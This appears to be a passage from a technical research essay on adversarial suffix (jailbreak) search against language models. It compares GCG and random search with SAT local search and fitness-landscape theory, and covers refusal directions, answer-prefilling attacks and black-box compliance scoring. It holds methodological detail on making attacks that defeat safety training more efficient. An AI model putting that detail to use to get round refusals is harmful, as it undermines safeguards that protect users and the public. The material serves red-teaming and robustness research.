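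Nurlanov and colleagues also recorded how many steps the full method took to find its first working suffix. It averaged 12 steps for Vicuna, 61 for Llama-3 and 173 for Llama-2, or about 12,000, 62,000 and 177,000 evaluations at 1,024 candidates per step. Such a search can make steady progress only if improvements are fairly common. For a random batch of 1,024 to contain an improvement half the time, about 0.07% of the neighbours must be improvements, or about 430 of the 640,000 neighbours of a 20-token suffix. The short runs on Vicuna suggest that its suffixes often have that many or more, at least early in a search.

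Random proposals work less well when useful tokens are rarer. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this in a 2024 competition to recover short trigger strings that the organisers had planted in five Llama-2 models. A five-token string has about 160,000 neighbours, and random search over the whole vocabulary was very inefficient, so a shortlist was essential. They compared the models' embedding tables to find the tokens that training on the triggers had probably changed most. This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over these shortlists won the competition. The winning entry also used gradients for some models, which improved it slightly, but most of the shortlist's value came from comparing the embeddings.

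### A rough gradient is enough

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (May 2026) keeps the shortlist but replaces the true gradient with a prediction. A linear formula estimates the gradient from numbers the model computes partway through its forward pass, so the search needs no backward pass. The researchers fitted the formula to the true gradients of 16,640 suffixes from searches on 80 requests, then tested it on 320 other requests. The searches ran for only 25 steps, with shortlists of 64 tokens per position.

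They also tested predicted gradients in attacks that change the embeddings directly, without choosing real tokens. These attacks follow the gradient for several steps without comparing candidates' exact losses. The table gives success rates in percent for both kinds of attack.

| Attack | Gradient | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | True | 49.4 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| GCG | Predicted | 50.9 | 19.4 | 4.4 |
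| Embedding attack, 10 steps | True | 72.1 | 49.3 | 35.6 |
| Embedding attack, 10 steps | Predicted | 18.7 | 15.4 | 3.9 |

For GCG, the differences were well within the margins of error. For the embedding attack, the predicted gradient did far worse than the true one, probably because its errors accumulated from step to step. GCG can tolerate a poor estimate because it computes the exact loss of each candidate before making a change, so a bad suggestion wastes one evaluation but doesn't affect later steps. The predictions were rough. In a separate embedding test on Qwen2.5-3B, 59 to 65% of the numbers in the predicted gradient had the right sign, compared with 50% for guessing.

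Predicted gradients let the program finish between 1.5 and 3 times as many GCG attacks in the same time. This gain is surprisingly large, because a backward pass should be a small part of a step that tests hundreds of candidates. It may depend on the implementation. The study doesn't show that GCG could do without gradient information, because the predictor learned from true gradients. The study's random baseline does no search, so it can't show how well random proposals would have done with the same exact loss checks.

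### Comparison with an exact estimate

In SAT, the first-order estimate has no error. In the formula with seven clauses, the clause $x \lor y \lor z$ is violated only if all three variables are 0, so the product $(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$ is 1 when the clause is violated and 0 otherwise. The product $x(1-y)$ does the same for $x \to y$. The score is the sum of seven such products. No product contains the same variable twice, so the score is linear in each variable, and the derivative gives the exact effect of flipping that variable. At 110, the derivative with respect to $z$ is −2, and flipping $z$ lowers the score from 2 to 0.

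The exact effects also take little computation. In a formula with 100 variables and 430 three-part clauses, each variable appears in about 13 clauses, and flipping it can't affect the others. Working out the effects of all 100 flips takes about 1,290 clause checks, only three times as many as scoring a single assignment. In a language model, changing one token affects the processing of every token after it, so there is no such shortcut for computing the exact effects.

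GSAT thus has exact values for what the gradient only estimates for GCG, and it still gets stuck at 000. Better estimates help a search find nearby improvements, but they can't help when there are none, or show which improvement leads to a solution.

A good estimate can save evaluations. For instance, if shortlisting raised the share of improvements among the tested candidates from 0.05% to 0.5%, the search would need only a quarter as many batches to find one. With a fixed budget, that saving could turn many failed runs into successes. In the equal-budget test on Llama-2, however, GCG failed on 55% of requests and random search on 58%. Either the gradient improved the candidates much less than in this example, or something other than a shortage of good candidates stopped most of the failed runs. The gradient may matter more on models where improvements are rarer.

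## How smooth the landscape is, and why

A good shortlist helps a search take its next step, but a search of many steps also needs each improvement to leave further improvements nearby. That happens if suffixes that share most of their tokens have similar losses. Researchers call such a landscape smooth, and call it rugged if replacing a single token can change the loss completely. No published study seems to have measured how smooth suffix landscapes are, so most of the evidence is indirect.

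### Correlation along a random walk

The standard measurement starts from a random candidate and keeps moving to a random neighbour, whatever its score. If $f(s_t)$ is the score after $t$ steps, the autocorrelation between scores $m$ steps apart is

$$\rho(m)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(s_t)f(s_{t+m})]-\mathbb{E}[f(s_t)]\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_{t+m})]}{\operatorname{var}(f(s_t))}.$$

A value near 1 means that scores $m$ steps apart are nearly the same, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) credits the measure to Weinberger, who also condensed it into a single number, the correlation length:

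$$\tau=-\frac{1}{\ln\rho(1)}.$$

If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes to fall to about 37%.

In the earlier formula with 20 variables and 380 implications, the score is the number of pairs of variables that disagree, apart from the contribution of the one long clause. There are 190 pairs, and flipping one variable reverses 19 of them and leaves the other nine tenths unchanged. So $\rho(1)$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the correlation length is about 4.5 steps. That is fairly smooth for 20 variables, yet descent from half of all starting points ends at the wrong assignment, where every variable is false.

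A second measure, the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance to the nearest solution, detects this problem. When lower scores are better, a clearly positive correlation means candidates closer to a solution tend to score better. For this formula the correlation is almost exactly zero, because reversing all 20 variables leaves the number of disagreeing pairs unchanged but turns a short distance into a long one. So a smooth landscape can still give no overall guidance toward a solution.

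*Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) points out that the distance measure requires knowing the best solution in advance. For suffixes, a researcher could measure the distance to the nearest known working suffix, but an undiscovered one may be closer.

### From smooth to rugged in the NK model

Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the NK model to give biologists random landscapes between the perfectly smooth and the uncorrelated. The score is a sum of contributions, one for each position. Each contribution depends on the symbol at its own position and the symbols at $K$ other positions, and every combination of those symbols gets an independent random value. With $K=0$, the positions don't interact, so a search can pick the best symbol at each one separately. When $K$ is large enough that each contribution depends on all positions, replacing any symbol redraws every contribution,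 so the landscape is uncorrelated.

The correlation between two strings of $L$ positions that differ in $d$ of them is the share of contributions that survive the change. A contribution survives only if none of its $K+1$ positions changed, which gives

$$\rho(d)=\frac{(L-K-1)!\,(L-d)!}{L!\,(L-K-1-d)!}.$$

Hwang and colleagues note that this holds whichever positions interact, as long as each contribution depends on its own position and $K$ others. For a single replacement, it reduces to $1-(K+1)/L$.

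The last two columns below also rest on the assumption that the positions fall into separate groups of $K+1$ and interact only within their group. Each group is then a small uncorrelated landscape. Nowak and Krug show that the average length of a walk is the number of groups times the average length within one group. The figures come from applying this rule to 20-token suffixes with a vocabulary of 32,000.

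| K | Correlation after one replacement | Correlation length in steps | Average steps before a greedy search stops | Share of suffixes that are local minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 20 | 1 in 10^90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 14.4 | 1 in 10^48 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1 in 7 × 10^20 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1 in 10^11 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 in 640,000 |

Even slight interaction creates many minima. At $K=1$ the correlation between neighbours is still 0.90, but the landscape has about 10^42 minima, where the additive landscape has one. As $K$ rises, the greedy search gets shorter roughly in step with the correlation length, which fits a rule of thumb from Hwang and colleagues. *Fitness landscapes and evolution* explains why: if correlation disappears beyond some distance, the walk behaves like one that takes steps of that length on an uncorrelated landscape.

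As $K$ increases, the overall guidance disappears before the local correlation does. *Human search in a fitness landscape* reports Jones and Forrest's finding that the correlation between score and distance quickly approaches zero once $K$ exceeds 3. Among the arrangements Nowak and Krug tested, separate groups give the shortest walks for a given $K$. Walks are longer when each position interacts with randomly chosen others, so the table's step counts are on the low side for other arrangements.

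### What long runs say about correlation

In Xiao's runs on Llama-3, GCG's loss fell until step 500, which suggests that suffix landscapes are correlated. On an uncorrelated landscape, a greedy search would stop after about two steps, and GCG's loss would fluctuate around the level it reached in the first step.

Loss curves can be misleading because many show the best loss found so far. That number falls slowly even when a program only guesses, and averaging over many runs makes the decline look steady.

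Fort's experiment on Pythia-70M, which used random target strings, rules out guessing more clearly. With 16.7 adjustable positions, the program tried about 835,000 prompts per run, and half of the runs with two-token targets succeeded. On an uncorrelated landscape, each prompt would be an independent guess at one of 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, so at most one run in 3,000 would succeed. With twice as many positions, half of the runs with four-token targets succeeded, whereas guessing would succeed in less than one run in a trillion. The losses of neighbouring prompts must therefore have been related, at least on that model.

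A long decline in loss rules out the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't distinguish $K=0$ from $K=4$. Even on the perfectly additive landscape ($K=0$), a greedy search needs only 20 steps, so a GCG run that improves for hundreds of steps hasn't found a smoother landscape. GCG takes longer because it tests so few of the neighbours at each step and often settles for a small gain.

### Signs of ruggedness

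Andriushchenko and colleagues found that lengthening the suffix helped their random search only up to about 25 tokens, although longer suffixes should reach lower losses because they give the search more tokens to adjust. They tested different lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 iterations per run. On average, the chosen first token of the answer was most likely with 25-token suffixes. They attribute the decline beyond that length to a complex loss landscape.

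On an additive landscape, the limit of 1,000 iterations wouldn't be enough to make longer suffixes do worse, even though it leaves less time for each position. With one proposal per iteration, each position gets about 40 proposals in a 25-token suffix and only 17 in a 60-token one. Suppose that every token's effect is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of 40 draws is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of 17 about 1.8. Added up over all positions, that is 54 standard deviations for the short suffix and 107 for the long one. The search would therefore still do better with 60 tokens, so the worse results for longer suffixes make some interaction between tokens likely.

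The calculation assumes that both suffixes start out equally good, which may not be true. A long string of unrelated text can make an agreeable answer less likely before the search has changed anything. Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw models given very long suffixes answer some unrelated request. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate, even though another length had a worse average loss.

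*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found a similar decline for a universal suffix against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist prompt injection. The success rate on new cases fell to 64.1% when the suffix grew from 20 to 25 tokens, and to 45.5% with 30. The paper suggests that the longer suffixes overfitted the training cases. The decline is therefore weak evidence about ruggedness, which would worsen the loss on the training cases themselves.

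The starting point also affects where a search ends. Cardoso and colleagues, whose runs from identical starts ended at quite different levels, also compared two starting prompts for GCG on Gemma 2 2B, one written by the model itself and one made of random tokens. These had been the best and worst of six starting prompts in an earlier benchmark. The model-written prompt led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons.

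On a landscape with a single minimum, a long enough greedy search would give the same result from any starting prompt. These runs were short, so some of the 62% may just reflect a head start. Fluent text may also lie in a better region of the landscape, in which case a better starting prompt would still help in longer runs.

A good starting suffix can greatly shorten the search. When Andriushchenko and colleagues began from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, and under 10% needed as many as 4,000. The landscapes of different requests must therefore resemble each other, as the overlap between their solution sets also suggests.

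Some searches stop improving. The study of prompt injection defences ends a GCG run once its best loss has stayed essentially unchanged for 250 steps. It describes such runs as stuck in local minima, but they may just have failed to find improvements that were still available.

### Measurements on ordinary prompts

The closest published measurements are of ordinary instructions. In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) asked Llama 3.2 models to find errors in short statements and scored each prompt by accuracy. One set of 1,024 prompts used a fixed sentence that told the model to pay attention to some combination of ten kinds of error. For the other set, a program varied 1,000 prompts to make them as different from each other as possible. Hintze calculated how the correlation between two prompts' accuracy depended on the distance between their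 embeddings, rather than taking random walks over single tokens.

For the systematic set, the correlation fell steadily with distance, which Hintze takes as a sign of a smooth landscape. For the varied set, the correlation was low for the closest pairs, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell. He calls this landscape rugged. He used the same model and task for both sets, so how smooth the landscape looked depended on which prompts he sampled.

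Hintze then simulated a person who improves a prompt through small changes. The program started from the 50 worst prompts in each set and moved at random between prompts, with a limit on the distance of each step. In the systematic set, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the varied set, accuracy stayed at about 0.086 until the maximum step reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then rose to 0.54.

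The sampling could have produced much of this effect, which Hintze presents as confirmation that the second landscape is rugged. No two prompts in the varied set were closer than 0.102, so a program limited to shorter steps could not move from any prompt to another. Even slightly longer steps would have reached few neighbours, since the prompts were chosen to be far apart.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a similar distance measure on prompts from their own optimisation runs. On two tasks, writing financial formulas and operating apps, the landscape was rugged, and prompts only a short distance apart were no longer correlated in accuracy. On a third, labelling financial terms, the correlation extended about four times as far. Different search methods did best on the two rugged tasks, so ruggedness didn't predict which method would win. Zhu and colleagues also say that prompt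 optimisers explore only coherent instructions, not the full space of token strings. Suffix search isn't limited to coherent instructions, so their results may not carry over to it.

Mambwe (2026), in *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, measured every point in a small landscape, the 720 possible orders of six fixed instructions such as "plan" and "compute". Each order was scored by how many of 32 maths questions Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered correctly, and accuracy ranged from 6.3% to 96.9%. The correlation between neighbouring orders' scores was 0.55 when neighbours differed by moving one instruction, 0.41 when they differed by swapping two, and 0.30 when they differed by reversing a stretch. Error rate had a correlation of 0.35 with distance to a best order, so overall the landscape gave a search some guidance towards the best orders.

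This smoothness hardly helped, because 60 of the 720 orders tied for best. An evolutionary search needed 9.9 evaluations on average to find one of them and random sampling needed 10.8, a difference well within the margin of error. On another landscape, made from seven parts of a neural network, neighbours were almost uncorrelated, and the evolutionary search found a best order in only 19 of 40 runs, compared with 30 of 40 for random sampling. Smoothness helps most when solutions are too rare to find by guessing, as they probably are in suffix search.

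### A measurement nobody has published

None of these studies measured suffixes, and nobody appears to have published the autocorrelation of the target loss along a random walk over them. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes a common procedure for measuring it, which uses about 1,000 walks, each with as many steps as the string has positions. For 20-token suffixes, this would take 21,000 loss evaluations, about a twelfth of a full GCG run.

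*Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out that a random walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape has similar statistics everywhere. Nearly all random suffixes have high losses, while a successful search spends most of its time among suffixes with unusually low losses. The region around these suffixes could be much smoother or much more rugged than the rest, so a useful study would also start walks from suffixes at several stages of a search.

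### One refusal signal that many tokens can lower

Research on the inside of language models suggests one reason the landscape might be smooth. Every layer of a model adds something to the activations, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for the part of the activations that controls refusal. It averages the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and any activation can have more or less of it.

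Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from all activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma-7B responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

If refusal depends mainly on how strongly one signal is present, a suffix only has to lower that signal, and many unrelated tokens could each lower it a little. Let $r$ be the strength of the signal without a suffix and $w_i(v)$ the effect of token $v$ at position $i$. In the simplest case, the strength with the suffix is

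$$r+\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i(v_i),$$

which is an NK landscape with $K=0$. A search could improve one position at a time, in any order, and never reach a dead end. This would still be true if the loss were a complicated function of the signal, as long as a weaker signal always meant a lower loss.

This argument depends mainly on the effects of different tokens adding up, at least roughly. Having a single number as the loss is not enough, because a hash of the text is also a single number and its landscape is completely uncorrelated. The structure of the model makes rough additivity plausible, since its layers add their outputs together and its attention heads (which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) take weighted averages over tokens. However, the weights in each average have a fixed total, so a token that attracts more attention reduces the influence of the others. *Logit-Gap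 Steering* (2025) treats token effects as additive and reports suffixes that work, which suggests that the approximation is not far off.

Arditi and colleagues also tested directly whether a suffix affects the signal. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions, each with no suffix, with one adversarial suffix that worked on the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the signal along the refusal direction was strong without a suffix and stayed strong with the random one. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial suffix.

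Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, and they say that their result isn't a full explanation. They also note that earlier work found that suffixes barely changed a related direction, for harmfulness. The most important gap for understanding the landscape is that they looked only at a finished suffix. If many tokens each lower the signal a little, the signal should weaken gradually during a search. If it dropped suddenly near the end, something else would have had to guide most of the search.

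Some evidence suggests that different suffixes work through similar internal signals. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that breaks activations down into features and compared the most active features for suffixes found on different models. The average overlap between two suffixes was 0.36 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. That would fit a shared target inside the models, but the suffixes came from the same kind of search and may also resemble each other in ways unrelated to refusal.

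### What several refusal directions would change

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any mixture of the directions in a set strengthened refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found several closely related directions and suggests that refusal occupies a curved region of the activation space.

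With more than one refusal signal, a greedy search can reach a dead end even if token effects add up perfectly. Suppose a model has two refusal signals, both at strength 2, and the stronger one determines how likely the model is to refuse. One token replacement lowers the first signal by 2 and raises the second by 1, and another does the reverse. Either one alone brings the stronger signal to 3, so a greedy search rejects both. Together they would bring both signals down to 1.

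If the model instead adds its signals together, each of these replacements lowers the total from 4 to 3 and the dead end disappears. Whether the search gets stuck here therefore depends on how the model combines the signals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the simpler picture. It reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the directions share, alongside other features that mainly affect the style of the refusal. However, removing a direction left other refusal components in place, so a suffix may still have to deal with more than one component.

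### The first few answer tokens

A related argument is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Training examples of refusals usually open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model can learn to refuse by changing how it begins an answer and little else. If so, a model that has begun to comply would be likely to continue.

Some interfaces let the user write the opening of the model's answer, which allows a direct test. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined this with a hand-written prompt on Claude models from 2023 and 2024. With one attempt per request, the prompt alone got Claude 3 Haiku to comply with none of 50 requests, and supplying the opening raised this to 96%. On Claude 2.1, the same change raised compliance only from 0% to 14%. The first few tokens therefore mattered much more for Claude 3 Haiku than for Claude 2.1, so the argument can't hold equally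 for every kind of safety training.

Where it does hold, the search has a much simpler task. A model computes its next-token probabilities from the final activation $x$ at the last position. Each vocabulary token $v$ has its own list of weights $u_v$, and for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\log p(a)-\log p(b)=(u_a-u_b)^{\top}x.$$

The choice between an agreeable first word and an apologetic one thus depends on the component of $x$ along a single direction. That direction may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues found, but the search again has only one quantity to change. To produce a long exact string, the model must instead choose the right token at every position, and a replacement that makes one of those tokens more likely can make another less likely.

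This fits the comparison by Zou and colleagues, in which AutoPrompt was far better at getting Vicuna to comply with requests than at getting it to output exact strings. GCG also elicited most of the exact strings, so the harder landscape was still searchable.

Neither account can fully explain the smoothness. Pythia-70M has had no safety training and has no refusals to suppress, yet Fort's simple search could still steer it to random strings. Some correlation between neighbouring prompts therefore seems to be a general property of language models. The way models refuse may make suffix search even easier, because a single early choice, controlled by a few internal signals, can decide the whole answer.

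## Plateaus and hidden scores

A landscape can also be so smooth that it is flat. If a candidate's neighbours all have the same score as the candidate, the scores can't guide the search. SAT searches spend most of their time on such plateaus. Suffix searches hardly ever do when they use the target loss, but they face the same problem when the attacker can't see the loss.

### Why neighbouring assignments tie

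The score of an assignment is a whole number, and a single flip affects only a few clauses. In a random formula with 100 variables and 430 three-part clauses, each variable appears in about 13 clauses. Flipping a variable breaks a clause only if it supplies the clause's only true part, which happens in one of the seven ways to satisfy a three-part clause. If all seven are equally common, a flip breaks about 1.8 clauses on average and breaks none about 16% of the time. Close to a solution, hardly any violated clauses are left to repair, so most flips that break nothing also leave the score unchanged. By this rough estimate, an assignment there ties with about 16 of its 100 neighbours.

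Gent and Walsh, in *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT*, counted how many equally good flips GSAT had to choose from. On the plateaus of formulas with 4.3 clauses per variable, the average settled at about 10% of the variables. With six clauses per variable, it was about 5%, compared with 8% from the same estimate. The estimate is too high in both cases, but ties are clearly common.

They also followed single runs. On a formula with 500 variables and 2,150 clauses, the random starting assignment satisfied about seven eighths of the clauses. At first, a typical flip lowered the number of violated clauses by four, then by three, two and one, and each stage lasted about twice as long as the one before. After 115 flips the search reached a plateau. From then on, most flips left the number of violated clauses unchanged, and when an improvement was available, very few flips could produce it.

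Selman and Kautz found that the initial descent took only about the first 5% of the run on a formula with 100 variables. The plateaus were longer on harder formulas. Selman and Kautz also tried choosing better initial assignments for GSAT, but this hardly reduced the time to a solution because it shortened only the descent.

### Minima, benches and their exits

A search that has stopped improving may be on a bench, where sideways moves can still lead to a better score, or at a local minimum, where they can't. Frank and colleagues measured how common each is. They generated random formulas with 100 variables and 380 to 460 three-part clauses, and used a systematic solver to collect 1,000 satisfiable ones of each size. This range includes the point where half of all random formulas have a solution, at about 430 clauses.

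For each formula, they ran GSAT until it reached an assignment with a chosen number of violated clauses, from zero to five. They then listed every assignment that sideways moves could reach and checked whether any of them had a neighbour with fewer violated clauses.

About 85% of the plateaus with one violated clause were minima. The share was lower for plateaus with more violated clauses, but some with five were still minima. Larger formulas with the same ratio of clauses to variables had proportionally more minima.

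Most minima were small. Among the 900 minima with one violated clause on formulas with 430 clauses, the median size was 48 assignments, but 35 had more than 1,000, and some had as many as 10,000. Only three had a single assignment, so the isolated dead end in the seven-clause example is unusual. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times as large as minima.

The share of a bench's assignments that were exits varied widely, but on average it fell as the search got closer to a solution. One likely reason is that fewer flips can help. Five violated clauses contain up to 15 variables, but a single violated clause contains only three, and flipping one of them leads to a solution only if it breaks no other clause. Most benches still had many exits, and Frank and colleagues concluded that minima were the greater obstacle on these formulas.

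That ranking depends on the kind of formula. They also built formulas from ten groups of ten variables, with 20 clauses linking the groups. Some benches in these formulas were about ten times as large as those in ordinary random formulas, and a smaller share of their assignments were exits. The grouped formulas took considerably longer to solve, even though those with many clauses had proportionally fewer minima than ordinary formulas.

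These experiments covered only plateaus that GSAT reached, so the figures may not represent the whole landscape. They still help explain why a failed search is such weak evidence about whether a solution exists. Minima were smaller on formulas with no solution than on satisfiable ones, and became common at about one more violated clause. Frank and colleagues saw little hope of using such slight differences to tell the two kinds of formula apart.

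### What sideways moves cost

GSAT makes a sideways move whenever it can't improve, and it does much worse without these moves. In *Towards an Understanding of Hill-climbing Procedures for SAT*, Gent and Walsh (1993) changed GSAT's rule for choosing a flip in several ways. The table gives the average number of flips each version needed on 1,000 satisfiable formulas with 100 variables, including flips in failed tries.

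| Rule for choosing a flip | Average flips to a solution |
|---|---|
| Largest improvement, otherwise sideways (GSAT) | 12,600 |
| Smallest improvement, otherwise sideways | 12,800 |
| Improving and sideways flips treated alike | 17,100 |
| As GSAT, but ties go to the variable flipped longest ago | 3,740 |

The choice between tied flips mattered much more than the size of each improvement, which made almost no difference. When GSAT breaks ties at random, it can flip a variable and then flip it straight back. Choosing the variable that has gone longest without being flipped finds exits sooner, and Frank and colleagues think this is because it pushes the search across the plateau. A version that preferred sideways flips even when it could improve solved none of 25 formulas with only 50 variables.

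Sideways moves are wasted at a local minimum, which is hard to detect during the search. The search could list every assignment on the plateau and check for exits, which is quick for 48 assignments but slow for 10,000. Frank and colleagues describe an earlier program that did this and generally performed worse than plain local search. They believe large plateaus, though rare, contributed to the program's long running times.

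### What random noise costs

Random noise can get a search out of a minimum because it sometimes makes the score worse. Frank and colleagues measured how much worse the score has to get, using 1,000 formulas with 50 variables. From most minima, a path that violated one extra clause led to an assignment from which the score could fall again, but finding that path could mean examining tens of thousands of assignments. They stopped at the first place where the score could fall, which might lead only to another minimum, so reaching a better assignment may require violating more clauses.

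Gent and Walsh, in *Unsatisfied Variables in Local Search*, added noise to GSAT by having it flip a random variable from a violated clause with probability $p$ and follow its usual rule otherwise. On formulas with 100 variables, the average number of flips fell from 13,200 without noise to 6,140 at $p = 0.5$. Noise also made the length of each try much less important. But the version that picks the least recently flipped variable needed only 2,420 flips without noise. With noise, it needed 2,880 at the best setting they tried and even more at $p = 0.1$.

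The drawback of noise is that someone has to set its level. Gent and Walsh had to choose $p$ from a range only about 0.1 wide to get near-optimal results, and the range differed between versions of the search. McAllester, Selman and Kautz found similar sensitivity on formulas with 400 variables in *Evidence for Invariants in Local Search*. Their best WalkSAT variant solved almost 16% of the formulas within 10,000 flips at a noise setting of 60%, and less than half as many at 40%.

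They explain this by the average number of violated clauses during a run and how much that number varies. With too little noise, the average is low, but the number varies so little that the search rarely reaches zero. With too much noise, the number varies widely, but the average is too high. The best noise level was slightly above the one that minimised the ratio of the average to the variance. A researcher can estimate that ratio from a few short runs without solving the formula.

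In *An Adaptive Noise Mechanism for WalkSAT*, Hoos reports that on large, hard formulas even a small error in the noise setting can make a search take more than ten times as long. Too little noise was usually worse than too much. Hoos had the program adjust the noise itself. It starts with none, adds some when the score hasn't improved for one-sixth as many steps as the formula has clauses, and reduces it after an improvement. On four formulas that encode planning problems, this took between 8% and 29% more steps than the best fixed setting, which Hoos had found by solving each formula many times.

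### A score with almost no ties

The target loss makes sideways moves unnecessary. In a batch of 512 candidates, a single candidate nearly always has the lowest loss, if only by a tiny margin, so GCG doesn't need a rule for breaking ties. This fits Frank and colleagues' remark that real-valued scores are unlikely to produce plateaus, though they made it in passing and measured only SAT formulas.

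Rounding can bring back exact ties. Many language models compute in a number format called bfloat16, which has only 128 values between 2 and 4. If a program stored the loss in that format, many of the 512 candidates in a batch could tie. Programs can avoid this by computing the loss in a more precise format.

GCG has some noise built in, since it moves to a worse suffix when a batch contains no improvement. If 0.05% of a suffix's neighbours are improvements, about 77% of random batches will contain none. Researchers don't set the noise directly. It depends on the batch size and the quality of the shortlist, so reducing the batch to save computing time also makes the search noisier. The SAT results suggest that the amount of noise could greatly help or hurt the search.

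### When the searcher sees only yes or no

An attacker who can see only whether the model complied has a score with two values. Suppose the model always picks its most likely next token, so each suffix either works or doesn't, and working suffixes score 0 while the others score 1. Nearly the whole landscape is then one plateau. If one in 10^50 suffixes works, as in the earlier example, at most one in about 10^44 is next to a working one. The plateau is technically a bench because it has exits, but a search would have almost no chance of reaching one, much as on a landscape with no signal.

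The drop in loss from 7.8 to 5.5 in the first "purple garden gate" example disappears on such a landscape. With either suffix, a model that picks the most likely token starts its response with something other than the target, so both suffixes score 1. The small gains that guide GCG from its starting suffix to a working one would all leave the score unchanged.

*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that is flat for refusals and graded for other answers. It runs a genetic search, which keeps a group of candidate suffixes, recombines parts of the better ones and adds random changes. The search uses only the text of the model's answers. If an answer contains a stock refusal phrase, the suffix gets the worst possible score. Otherwise, the score measures how much more the answer resembles a target answer than a standard refusal. The search therefore gets graded feedback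 only after a suffix has avoided a refusal, which is much of the task.

The size of this plateau depends on whether the fixed score applies to the whole suffix or to each refused answer, which the paper leaves ambiguous. It gives the fixed score to the suffix, but its formula averages over the answers to 20 requests. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, about 6% of requests succeeded without any suffix. Suppose a poor suffix avoids refusal equally often. If one refusal is enough to give the whole suffix the fixed score, practically every such suffix is on the plateau, since the chance of avoiding refusal on all 20 requests is about 3 in 10^25. If the fixed score applies to each refused answer separately, about 29% of these suffixes get 20 refusals and tie for the worst score, while the rest get scores that the search can compare.

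The search kept ten candidates for 100 generations, and its suffixes succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests to that model. The plateau may have contributed to this low rate, but so may the small size of the search, which used at most 20,000 answers, whereas a full GCG run scores 256,000 candidates. Anifer and colleagues did not run the same search with a score that also graded refusals, so we can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed.

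### The price of estimating a hidden score

Most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, so an attacker can get a graded score by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the model complies. Two suffixes that both usually fail may have different compliance rates, which would let the attacker rank them. But estimates of those rates are noisy because they come from a limited number of answers.

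Suppose that one suffix has a compliance rate of $p_1$ and another a rate of $p_2$. A common standard for comparing them allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of answers needed for each suffix is then approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a compliance rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2% takes about 43,000 answers per suffix. A batch of 512 candidates would need about 22 million answers, and a GCG run has 500 such batches. If the model complies exactly when it opens with the target phrase, an attacker who sees probabilities can make the same comparison by running the model once per suffix. The losses would be 4.61 and 4.42, which are easy to tell apart.

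The next table shows how many samples it takes to detect a one-fifth improvement from different starting rates. The loss falls by 0.18 in every row.

| Compliance rates compared | Answers needed per suffix |
|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.012% | 4.3 million |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | 430,000 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |

At low success rates, the number of answers needed to detect a given relative improvement is inversely proportional to the starting rate. Counting answers therefore takes the most samples at the beginning of a search, when almost every answer is a refusal, and becomes practical once a suffix works fairly often. Larger improvements also take far fewer answers to detect. Telling a 1% success rate from 2% takes about 2,300 answers per suffix, while telling 1% from 10% takes about 100.

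Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of answers needed. If the judge wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as compliance, the measured rates become about 2.0% and 2.2% instead of 1.0% and 1.2%. The gap barely changes, but the false successes add noise, so the comparison now takes about 82,000 answers per suffix.

Local search can tolerate some wrong moves, so it doesn't need this much certainty at every step. With 1,000 answers for each of the two suffixes, the better one would have the higher count about two times in three. That might be enough for a search that compares one new candidate at a time with the current one, but it would be far too little for choosing from a large batch. If one candidate out of 512 had a rate of 1.2% and the others 1.0%, one of the others would almost certainly get the highest count by chance.

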